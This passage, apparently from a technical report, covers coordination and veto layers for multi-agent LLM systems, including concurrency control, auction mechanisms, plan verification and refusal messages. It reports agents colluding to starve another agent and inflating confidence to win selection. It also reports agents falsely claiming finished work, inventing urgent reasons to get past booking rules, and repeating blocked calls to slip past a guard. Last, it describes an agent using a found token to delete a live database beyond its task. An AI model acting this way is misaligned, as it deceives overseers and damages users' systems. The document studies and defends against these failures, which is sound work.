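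Fixed priority is better when one job clearly matters more, as when one agent is repairing an outage and another is compiling a report. The risk is starvation, where an agent waits indefinitely even though no rule forbids its action. Suppose both agents share one database connection, and a one-minute repair request arrives every minute. The report never runs, and the log contains only ordinary waits. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits. If repairs have priority 10 and the report starts at 1 and gains a level every ten minutes, the report reaches 10 after 90 minutes. A rule that breaks ties by waiting time then lets it run.

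Agents may also try to deny each other resources. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents competed for computing time and could pay for priority. In its reasoning, one agent planned to split the remaining eight cheap hours with a second agent, leaving none for the third. This single excerpt doesn't show how often agents make such plans. A rule that reserves some cheap hours for each agent would block the plan even if nobody detected the alliance.

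### Coordination failures as concurrency control

Databases have used methods called concurrency control to handle simultaneous operations for decades. In *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Li and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency errors. In one of their examples, a coding agent renames a function while another agent is writing code that calls it.

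They limit the claim to agents that read or change shared information while a model is generating a response. Agents with separate inputs face less risk, and poor reasoning or planning may be a bigger problem for them. The strongest evidence they cite is a study of coding agents, in which a team scored 63.3% when each agent had its own workspace and 55.5% when they shared one. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents without separate workspaces lowered the score. They also note that 36.9% of failures in one collection involved misalignment between agents, but this is weaker evidence because that category could include simple misunderstandings.

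Yang and colleagues argue against relying on better models to resolve conflicts by themselves, because some conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good each agent is. But concurrency control can't reconcile incompatible goals, such as those of the budget and capacity agents.

The two standard database methods for handling conflicts, locking and abort-and-retry, work poorly for agents. Locking everything an agent reads or changes until it finishes blocks other agents while its model runs. With abort-and-retry, agents run without locks, but an agent that relied on outdated information has to start again and loses minutes of work. Agents also read widely, for example by listing everything in a system, so almost any change affects something they have read.

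### CoAgent: two correct agents and a faulty release

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a conflict between two agents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. Each program runs from an image, a packaged copy of its code. A faulty update had left three services, including one called `geo`, on a bad image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of `geo`, a second copy that would later receive a small share of live traffic. B's instructions were to use whatever image `geo` was using.

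| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 s | B looks up which image `geo` uses, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from that image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. It wasn't running yet, so nothing would raise an alarm until the release sent customers to it. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had finished first, A would have found the canary along with the other faulty services. Lyu and colleagues point out that a stronger model would have done no better, because every step was correct when the agent took it.

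They ran the same pair of tasks under different methods:

| Method | Time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Good |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Good |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s | Good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good |

With locking, each agent needed to change something the other had locked for reading, so neither could continue. The system broke this deadlock by making B discard its work and start again. With abort and retry, B finished the task but failed the final check because A had changed services B had read, so it lost about 32 seconds of work.

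CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, sits between the agents and their tools. It ranks the agents before they start, and every tool declares what it reads and writes. CoAgent then applies three rules:

- **Reading:** an agent sees changes by agents ranked before it, but not by those ranked after it.
- **Notifying:** if an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. The model decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps.
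- **Undoing:** changes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent's change arrives late, CoAgent undoes any later-ranked changes that it should have come before, applies the late one, and puts the others back on top.

In the Kubernetes case, A ranked first. When A repaired `geo`, B received a notification, found that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected that setting. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change.

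The ranking prevents endless corrections. Suppose one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$, and another must set $y$ to half of $x$. If each reacts to the other's changes, they keep halving the numbers forever. With a fixed order, the first agent sets $x$ once, the second sets $y$ using the new $x$, and both stop.

A change may destroy the information needed to undo it, so each tool saves that information before it acts. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first copies it.

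Lyu and colleagues prove that the final state is the same as if the agents had run one at a time in rank order. The proof assumes that each agent would succeed alone, that agents act only through tools with correct declarations, and that a notified agent correctly judges what to repair.

Correct declarations are hard to get on a system that offers only a command line. In CoAgent, a second LLM agent writes the missing tools, along with their declarations and undo steps. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks. Agents using these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an unrestricted command line. But if the tool-writing agent doesn't declare something a tool changes, CoAgent won't send a notification about that change.

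The main test used ten pairs of tasks, half from office work and half from cluster maintenance, with ten trials per pair. Speed and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) are relative to running the agents one at a time.

| Method | Speed | Tokens | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locking | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
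| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | The model misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials |

Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to collide, so the 13% doesn't indicate how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary use. They also tested only two agents at a time, and more agents would presumably produce more notifications.

The 5% error rate comes from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. Still, an agent can read a notification and wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter, whereas it can't ignore a lock. A veto layer can add a rule for cases where such a mistake would be serious. Here, it could block traffic to any canary whose image differs from the live service's.

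### Effects that nobody can undo

Retrying and undoing don't help once an agent has sent an email or made a payment. CoAgent therefore refuses calls to tools with irreversible effects until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, then notifies the waiting agent that it can proceed. This preserves the guarantee, but one slow agent can hold up every payment by the agents ranked after it. A production system would need a time limit on the wait and someone to alert when it expires.

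A corrective action may not undo all the effects of the original one. Mraz and colleagues give the example of an agent that deploys software through an outside service. The deployment is visible at once, so other systems may act on it before anyone detects a conflict. Similarly, a customer's account may be overdrawn before a mistaken payment is returned.

For irreversible effects, the layer therefore has to choose between the agents before either acts. It can use a queue, a priority, a lock, a reservation or joint optimisation, or ask a person to decide. Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services also accept tentative changes, which take effect only once the caller confirms them. They leave open how long a tentative change should last. Too short a limit may cancel the work of an agent that legitimately needs hours.

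### Choosing the most valuable combination

Suppose a team has a budget of 10 and three agents make requests:

| Request | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

If the layer serves A first, 4 units remain, which isn't enough for B or C, so the total value is 5. If it refuses A, it can serve both B and C for a total of 8. Giving priority to the most valuable request would therefore be a mistake. *XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a common shortcut, serving requests in order of value per unit of resource, but this would also be a mistake here because it picks A first.

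To find the best combination, the layer has to consider the requests together. With $x_i = 1$ if it grants request $i$ and $x_i = 0$ if it doesn't, the problem is

$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le 10.$$

Three requests give only eight combinations to check, but thirty give more than a billion, so larger cases need an optimisation method. The layer also has to wait for requests to arrive. If A arrives an hour before the others, someone must decide whether to keep it waiting for requests that may never come. If pairs like B and C keep arriving, A can starve here too.

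### Who sets the values

A good result depends on accurate values. If the agents supply them, A can claim 9, which is more than the combined 8 of B and C. The layer then grants A's request, and the true total falls to 5.

One remedy is to charge each winner for what the others lose because of it. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The charge for a winner $i$ is

$$p_i = (\text{best total for the others without } i) - (\text{total the others get with } i).$$

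If A claims 9 and wins, B and C lose a combined 8, so A pays 8 for something worth 5 to it. If everyone is honest, B and C win. Without B, the best total the other agents could get is 5, by serving A. With B, they get 4, which is C's value. B therefore pays the difference of 1 for something worth 4 to it and comes out 3 ahead. As *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) explains, an agent in this mechanism does best by reporting its true value, whatever the others report.

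That holds only if the layer finds the true optimum. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025) notes that approximate methods lose the exact guarantee. For example, if everyone is honest, the value-per-unit shortcut picks A and gives B nothing. If B claims 4.2 instead of 4, its claimed value per unit rises to 0.84, so the shortcut picks B first and then C. B still pays only 1, so it gains 3 by exaggerating.

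LLM agents do exaggerate when it pays. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had six agents report how confident they were in their own contributions, and a coordinator selected the top two. When the stated payoff depended only on selection, average confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The penalty for exaggerating by $d$ grows as $\eta d^2$, where $\eta$ is its weight, while selection brings a fixed benefit $b$. Exaggeration pays whenever

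$$b > \eta d^2,$$

which is always true for an agent close enough to the cutoff.

Other payment rules worked much better than the simple penalty. In a version where a tool calculated the payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the simple penalty. Cancelling out the benefit of being selected reduced this to 2.1%, and adding a VCG-style charge reduced it to 0.8%. To do this, the platform has to know what selection is worth to each agent.

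Some models don't follow the incentives precisely. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One small Llama model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, while another did so only once, with bids from 75 to 100. Both won every time, so monitoring only the winner would have missed the difference. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents mostly reported their preferences truthfully under rules that give no advantage to lying, and some gained by misreporting under a rule that can reward it.

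*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) objects that VCG assumes each agent has one true valuation, while an LLM agent's preferences can change with its prompt. It proves that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honesty no longer the best strategy. This matters less if the operator fixes each agent's valuation.

When all the agents work for one company, it seems simplest not to ask them for values. People can set the values in advance, or the layer can compute them from records, such as the number of customers waiting. Charges make more sense when the agents have different owners who would be spending their own money.

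### Running as many actions as possible

If every action has the same value, the best combination is the largest set of actions that can run together. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot arms that share a workspace. Each arm picks its own action and sends the coordinator, LDT-Coord, a short list of the action's conditions. These may include exclusive use of an object or place, a partner moving at the same time, or a state that another arm maintains, such as an open cabinet door.

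LDT-Coord repeatedly removes actions whose conditions fail until the rest are compatible. When two arms compete for the same thing, it keeps the action that puts an object in its final place, then the one that leaves an object closest to its destination. If the actions still tie, the arm with the lower number wins, so a high-numbered arm that keeps tying could lose indefinitely if objects keep arriving. An arm that loses a contest receives "yield" and chooses again, while one that lacks a partner or a required state receives "wait" and keeps its plan.

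This method finds the largest set only in simple cases. Suppose arm 1 wants to put a cube on a panel, arm 2 wants the same cube, and arm 3 wants to put something else on the same panel. If arm 1 has priority, LDT-Coord stops arms 2 and 3, although they could have moved together, which is the same mistake as serving request A first.

In simulation, teams using LDT-Coord succeeded in 64.0% of episodes. Two systems in which the arms discussed their plans scored 58.0% and 70.0%, but they sent more than 70 times as much data. A conventional scheduler without a central language model did best, at 73.3%. Removing LDT-Coord's conflict rules increased attempted collisions by about 30% but hardly changed the success rate, so the rules mainly prevented wasted movements.

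A learned policy saves bandwidth by deciding when each arm reports. An arm that doesn't report acts without the coordinator checking its action. This breaks complete mediation, so a safety-critical system would need every arm to report or a separate way to prevent collisions.

### Negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure

Agents can also bargain, which lets them keep their objectives private. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated power grid with two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the hour tested, one agent's goal was to cut costs by running diesel generators and discharging batteries, while the other's was to save fuel and charge the batteries in case of an outage.

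The agents either negotiated directly, worked through a third LLM acting as mediator, or followed a fixed procedure. The procedure combines the agents' proposals $x_{i,k}$ in round $k$ into a weighted average $c_k$, with weights

$$w_{i,k} = \frac{\text{distance from } x_{i,0} \text{ to } c_{k-1}}{\text{distance from } x_{i,k} \text{ to } c_{k-1}}.$$

An agent that has halved its original distance from the last compromise gets a weight of 2, so agents gain influence by being flexible. But an agent could also gain weight by opening with an extreme demand and then retreating. This study prevented that by instructing agents to open with their calculated optimum.

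Each method had 20 trials. A score of 1 means an agent got its best possible outcome, and 0 its worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the opening requests | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All three methods beat the midpoint because the agents cared about different things. The cost agent gave up most of its diesel generation in return for being able to discharge the batteries. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The averages don't show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the two agents is 0.12 with the mediator and 0.07 with the other methods. The conclusion is based on the spread of the individual trials.

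None of these methods guarantees agreement. In one run of the fixed procedure, the resilience agent refused to let the batteries discharge, and after ten rounds the procedure applied its last weighted average. Any negotiation needs a default like this for when agents don't agree, and the default favours whichever agent would lose less from it.

Albayaydh and Zhao found that agents often miss good trades. In one task, two agents divided two goods, and each agent valued a different good more. Splitting both goods evenly gives 75% of the best possible total. In free conversation, the agents that reached a deal averaged 75% to 76%. With a fixed message format, they always reached a deal and averaged 76% to 84%. A task with three agents succeeded once in 24 attempts, but a flawed set-up may explain much of the failure. The models were small, and current ones would probably bargain better.

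### Asking a person

A person can weigh considerations that nobody wrote down, such as a promise to a particular customer. But waiting for a person takes time, and the facts may change in the meantime unless the layer reserves what the agents need. Mraz and colleagues note that time-critical work can't wait for a human checkpoint, so the layer needs a default in case nobody answers. For a payment, the default can be to do nothing. For an outage, it should probably be to follow a priority that someone chose in advance.

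People also can't review every conflict between fast agents, so it makes more sense to ask them about those that are costly, irreversible or recurring, and to turn their answers into rules where possible. For example, if a manager decides that capacity matters more than the server budget during a sale, the layer can record that priority with an end date and apply it to later conflicts of the same kind.

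## What the agent does after a refusal

After a refusal, the agent has a message instead of the result it expected, and the outcome of its task depends on what it does next. The layer may have blocked the call because it is forbidden, or only because another agent took the last credit in a shared budget first.

### How a correct refusal can spoil a task

When a layer refuses an action, the agent's earlier steps may already have taken effect. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an unguarded airline agent whose customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which makes a ticket cancellable, and then cancelled both without checking whether any flight had already departed. A layer would have been right to refuse the cancellation, but the customer would still have had the upgrade. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) makes the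 more general point that a guard that acts only on state-changing calls can't repair a procedure that went wrong earlier, such as when an agent advises a customer before making any diagnosis.

The agent may also repeat the refused call. Reddy and colleagues saw this on one airline task, where the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Other agents give up. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) had agents book a trip under company rules that forbade business class. AgentSpec, an earlier rule engine, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

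The worst thing an agent can do after a refusal is report that the work is done. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota while cleaning up a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents assert a missing value, or invent a reason for withholding it, 10–25% of the time, depending on the prompt. Those were tool failures rather than refusals, but a refused agent is in much the same position. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now look for false claims of success in their own models. A shop can generate the customer's confirmation from the refund record instead of relying on the agent's account.

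An agent that gets past one obstacle often still fails the task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 runs with errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably produce more errors that agents can't fix, so recovery may not explain the whole difference.

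### What a refusal message should contain

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of refusal message on the 278 tasks of τ²-bench with five small Qwen models. The paper's veto layer, LeanGuard, either reported only that the call had not run, or also named the violated rule and gave the agent a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

| | No layer | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
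|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The hint reduced repeated attempts and helped agents recover, but the two-point difference in completed tasks between the messages could be due to chance. The recovery rates look low partly because many refused actions had no acceptable version.

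For the customer who paid $64 for a camera and asked for $640 back, a useful message would contain:

- **What happened:** the refund did not run and no money moved.
- **The rule:** refunds can't exceed the payment.
- **The fact that failed:** the order record shows a payment of $64.
- **What to do next:** offer a refund of up to $64, or explain the refusal to the customer.
- **Whether to retry:** the same call will fail again unless the order record changes.

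The layer should also mark the result as an error in its structured fields. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that the rate of invented answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure this way.

Telling an agent what to do next matters most when it should stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested a coding agent on six tasks that required data from a service that refused access, running each task with two Qwen models. Without extra guidance, the agent wrote a result file with invented contents in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with the other. When a note after the failed call explained that neither a retry nor different arguments would help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

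The note's position also affects whether the agent stops correctly. With no intervention, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases. This fell to 2% when Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the note to the user's earlier request. Keeping the failed call and putting the note after it resulted in 100%. A layer should therefore leave the refused call in the history.

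A refusal message that contains too much detail can show the agent how to get around the rule. In the travel task, the booking tool's own rejection revealed that business class required an urgent reason, and unguarded agents often responded by inventing one. As with approvals, the remedy is to check a source the agent can't write to. Anand and colleagues accept an urgent reason only if it appears in the user's original request. The agent may also pass the message on to the customer, so the message shouldn't reveal, for example, that the account is under investigation for fraud.

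A refused payment did not happen, but one that timed out may have gone through, so an agent wrongly advised to retry it could pay the customer twice. LeanGuard records each permitted call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, LeanGuard keeps the record and does not retry automatically. The agent should then look up the payment before doing anything else.

A layer can sometimes work out a corrected call itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument and searched for a small change that the rules would allow. They found one for 88 refusals, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the change was to send the refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so no agent received the suggestions. A permitted call isn't necessarily what the customer wants, so the layer should suggest it rather than run it.

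### Soteria: checking the plan before the first call

Soteria, the system by He, Desai and colleagues, tries to prevent refusals by checking the agent's whole plan before it calls any tool. It uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract gives the conditions a tool needs and what it guarantees afterwards. A policy specification is a formula over the sequence of calls. For example, the rule that an agent must confirm that no flight has been flown before cancelling a reservation becomes

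$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c':\text{NoFlown}\ \big(c' \prec c \,\wedge\, \text{id}(c')=\text{id}(c) \,\wedge\, \text{result}(c')=\text{true}\big),$$

where $c' \prec c$ means that call $c'$ comes before call $c$.

The agent writes its plan as a set of states joined by steps. A step can call a tool, and a guard, which is a condition on the data so far, determines whether the agent may take it. Here is a simplified plan for a request to cancel a reservation:

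| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Read the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Compute the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if 24 hours or less, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |

The plan leaves out the check for flown flights, although it looks sensible. Soteria translates the plan into a form that Dafny, an automatic program verifier, can check for three properties.

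The first is that every call meets its tool's conditions. Let $\Sigma(s)$ be everything known when the plan reaches state $s$, $g$ the guard on the step, and $P$ the tool's precondition. The verifier must prove

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P.$$

The second property is progress. Every state must be reachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one guard must hold:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n.$$

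The cancellation plan passes because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or more than 24 hours old. If the second guard required more than 48 hours, a booking made 30 hours ago would satisfy neither guard, and the agent would be stuck.

The third property is that every path satisfies the policy. The verifier keeps a log of the calls along each path. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the path violates the policy. Soteria rejects the plan and returns the failed specification to the planner, which adds a state that runs the check before the cancellation. If no plan passes after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

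Writing one long plan is error-prone, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. With the library, 65 of 68 planning attempts produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks each call against the specifications before it runs. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps and removes branches that new results rule out, such as cancellation if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old. If the agent tries to cancel without checking whether any flight has already been flown, the monitor blocks the call and tells the agent to check first. The agent may take harmless steps outside the plan, such as looking up another reservation, although a stricter mode forbids this.

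Checking a plan in advance also helps with requirements about what the agent must do later. A monitor can't force an agent to read a file back after writing it, but the verifier can reject a plan that omits this step.

### Where Soteria's gains come from

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks came from τ²-bench's airline and retail domains and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and other tools. They compared Soteria with four baselines: an unguarded agent, an LLM judge and two rule-based monitors. Soteria had no violations with any model (100% conformance), while no baseline exceeded 93%. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, with the best baseline first and Soteria second.

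| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Toolathlon (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best baseline. As with Agent-C, its perfect conformance mainly shows that the monitor works. While auditing the results, the researchers also corrected wrongly encoded specifications and added missing ones by hand. A team applying Soteria to a new policy would start with similar errors, and the monitor would enforce them.

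The measure of success also favours Soteria, because it counts a task completed with a violation as a failure. If violations are ignored, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks and Soteria completed 18.6%. Many of the Toolathlon rules require good habits, such as reading a file back after writing it. Someone who only wants a correct file might prefer the unguarded agent.

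Much of the gain seems to come from planning rather than from better recovery after refusals. On retail tasks that required a database change, the unguarded Opus agent called the right tool only 57% of the time and often passed the customer to a human instead. Soteria's plan specified which change to make. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, so the gain might be smaller at higher effort.

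He and colleagues never tested the monitor without a plan, so they didn't measure how much the plan helps after a refusal. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, which blocks calls but has no plan. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria had only three planning retries in that test instead of eight.

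With Opus, Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### MENTOR: advice with every refusal

Before deployment, MENTOR uses a language model to translate a company manual into temporal rules and constraints on call arguments. It then checks each call without asking the agent for a plan. Like the shields for robots, it blocks any call that breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. It also marks a call as progressing if the call brings an unfinished duty closer to completion.

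The travel manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and supplies the missing call, `check_distance(origin="Toronto", destination="Chicago")`. If the agent later tries to book a business-class flight without an urgent reason, a solver looks for permitted arguments, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy.

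MENTOR also stops the agent from ending the task while a duty remains open. This prevents agents from quietly giving up, but it could keep an agent working on an impossible task, such as booking a seat when every seat is sold. In the main tests, MENTOR therefore let the agent stop after 25 calls. A production system should let the agent report an impossible task sooner.

With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini completed 61% of adapted τ²-bench airline tasks in all five attempts, up from 34%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 55% to 64% on the same tasks, but only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. The comparison with AgentSpec suggests that blocking with advice helps more than blocking alone, since Anand and colleagues used the same translation procedure to generate both systems' rules. On airline tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 46% of single attempts without a guard, 51% with AgentSpec and 75% with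 MENTOR. But on one set of office tasks, the larger Qwen3.6-27B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with MENTOR.

Some models ignore the advice that comes with a refusal. In a simulated clinic, Llama 3.1 8B tried to give a patient food without checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested the check, but the agent tried other things, repeated the blocked call and never treated the patient. A second version of MENTOR sets the probability of forbidden tool names to zero while the model writes its call. With this version, the agent completed the treatment. Like Agent-C's token-level method, this version needs an open-weight model.

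MENTOR also needs a model to turn free text into facts. Qwen3-8B completed 80% of the clinic tasks in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 extracted the facts, but at most 7% when open-weight models without special training did.

### Four hand-written gates

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks, called gates, for the airline domain of τ²-bench, which is much simpler machinery. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent could be expected to complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

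The gain was concentrated on the 26 tasks where a gate refused at least one call. Success there rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the small rise on the other tasks could be chance. To judge the gates, Reddy and colleagues checked whether each refused call appeared in the benchmark's reference solution:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 |
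| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers can't change | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate accounts for most of the improvement. In a set of five gates that included these four, it was the only one whose removal lowered success. It was particularly useful on a task where the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in 16 of 16 runs of that task, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, which would not have been apparent from the overall success rate alone.

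Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to the airline tools' lack of policy checks. In 78% of the unguarded agent's failures, the database ended up wrong with no warning. A gate turns such a failure into a refusal that the agent can respond to. This helps only if the database contains enough information to decide whether the call is allowed and the agent attempts forbidden calls.

Two further tests support this explanation. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, success was 62.5% without added gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be chance. Part of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected retries. On a general tool-calling benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the tool definitions refused no calls in 200 tasks.

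A newer model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and on three tasks the gates made the agent do worse. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them, and they didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining why it was blocked.

### When safety costs no useful work

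He and colleagues conclude that "safety and utility need not be traded off". Their results and those of Reddy and colleagues show that the trade-off can be avoided, but both depended on favourable conditions. The most important condition was that breaking the policy often meant failing the task, as with forbidden airline cancellations. Soteria's measure goes further by counting every violation as a failure.

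Blocking also matters little if the agent rarely breaks the rules. Sankar and colleagues found forbidden changes in only 28 of 1,390 unguarded τ²-bench conversations, so there was little to gain, and LeanGuard slightly lowered task success even with helpful messages. NOMOS's compiled rules likewise produced no clear gain in task success.

After a refusal, the agent still needs an acceptable way to finish the task. Sankar and colleagues also ran LeanGuard on DTap, a security benchmark, allowing the agent to read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but that of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, the restriction didn't reduce useful work.

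Finally, the rules must rarely block legitimate work. Kang, Yu and Hwang tested ToolGuard's generated checks on airline tasks with GPT-5.4. The checks raised success on tasks that required a refusal from 86.5% to 96.9%, but lowered success on permitted changes from 43.3% to 21.2%. Their own system, PolicyGuide, raised both, to 97.9% and 58.7%, by having a second model track the agent's place in the procedure and recommend the next step. But PolicyGuide doesn't guarantee that every unauthorised change is blocked. After it intercepts one, it stops intercepting until the customer's next message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call can get it through. A shop could use this kind of guidance for the conversation and keep a strict rule on the refund itself.

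## Failures the layer does not catch

Suppose an agent is suspected of causing an outage, and its team goes through the veto layer's log. Every call that ran complied with the rules. It is tempting to argue that the agent never broke a rule, so it did no harm. That argument needs four premises:

1. The layer checked every effect the agent had.
2. The facts it used were true.
3. The rules matched the written policy.
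4. The policy ruled out the harm.

If the layer checked every effect against true facts, no effect broke a rule. If the rules also matched the policy, no effect broke the policy, and if the policy also ruled out every harm, no harm occurred. The log can't show that any of these conditions held, because it records only the calls that reached the layer and the verdicts it gave.

### Effects reached by an unchecked route

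Damage by agents with valid access is not rare. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker, though Cyera sells security products. One of the best documented cases began with an unguarded route.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the developer's machine and used it to delete the database's disk volume through Railway's API. The token was valid for the whole account, so Railway deleted the volume at once. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's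 web dashboard, but not one made through the API. The data disappeared in nine seconds, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Railway later recovered all of it.

A veto layer that checked only calls to a list of named tools would have missed the deletion, because the agent sent the request from a command line. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests from two common Python libraries, but Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee about other channels. If the agent ran its commands through a tool, FORGE could intercept that call, but a rule would still have to identify the deletion from the text of the command.

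Two rules could have stopped the deletion. One was for Railway to apply its 48-hour deletion delay, which Abdelwahab had described in a February post, to every route, including the API. Railway had good reason to do so, because another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) announced the delay for the API on 1 May, a week after PocketOS lost its database.

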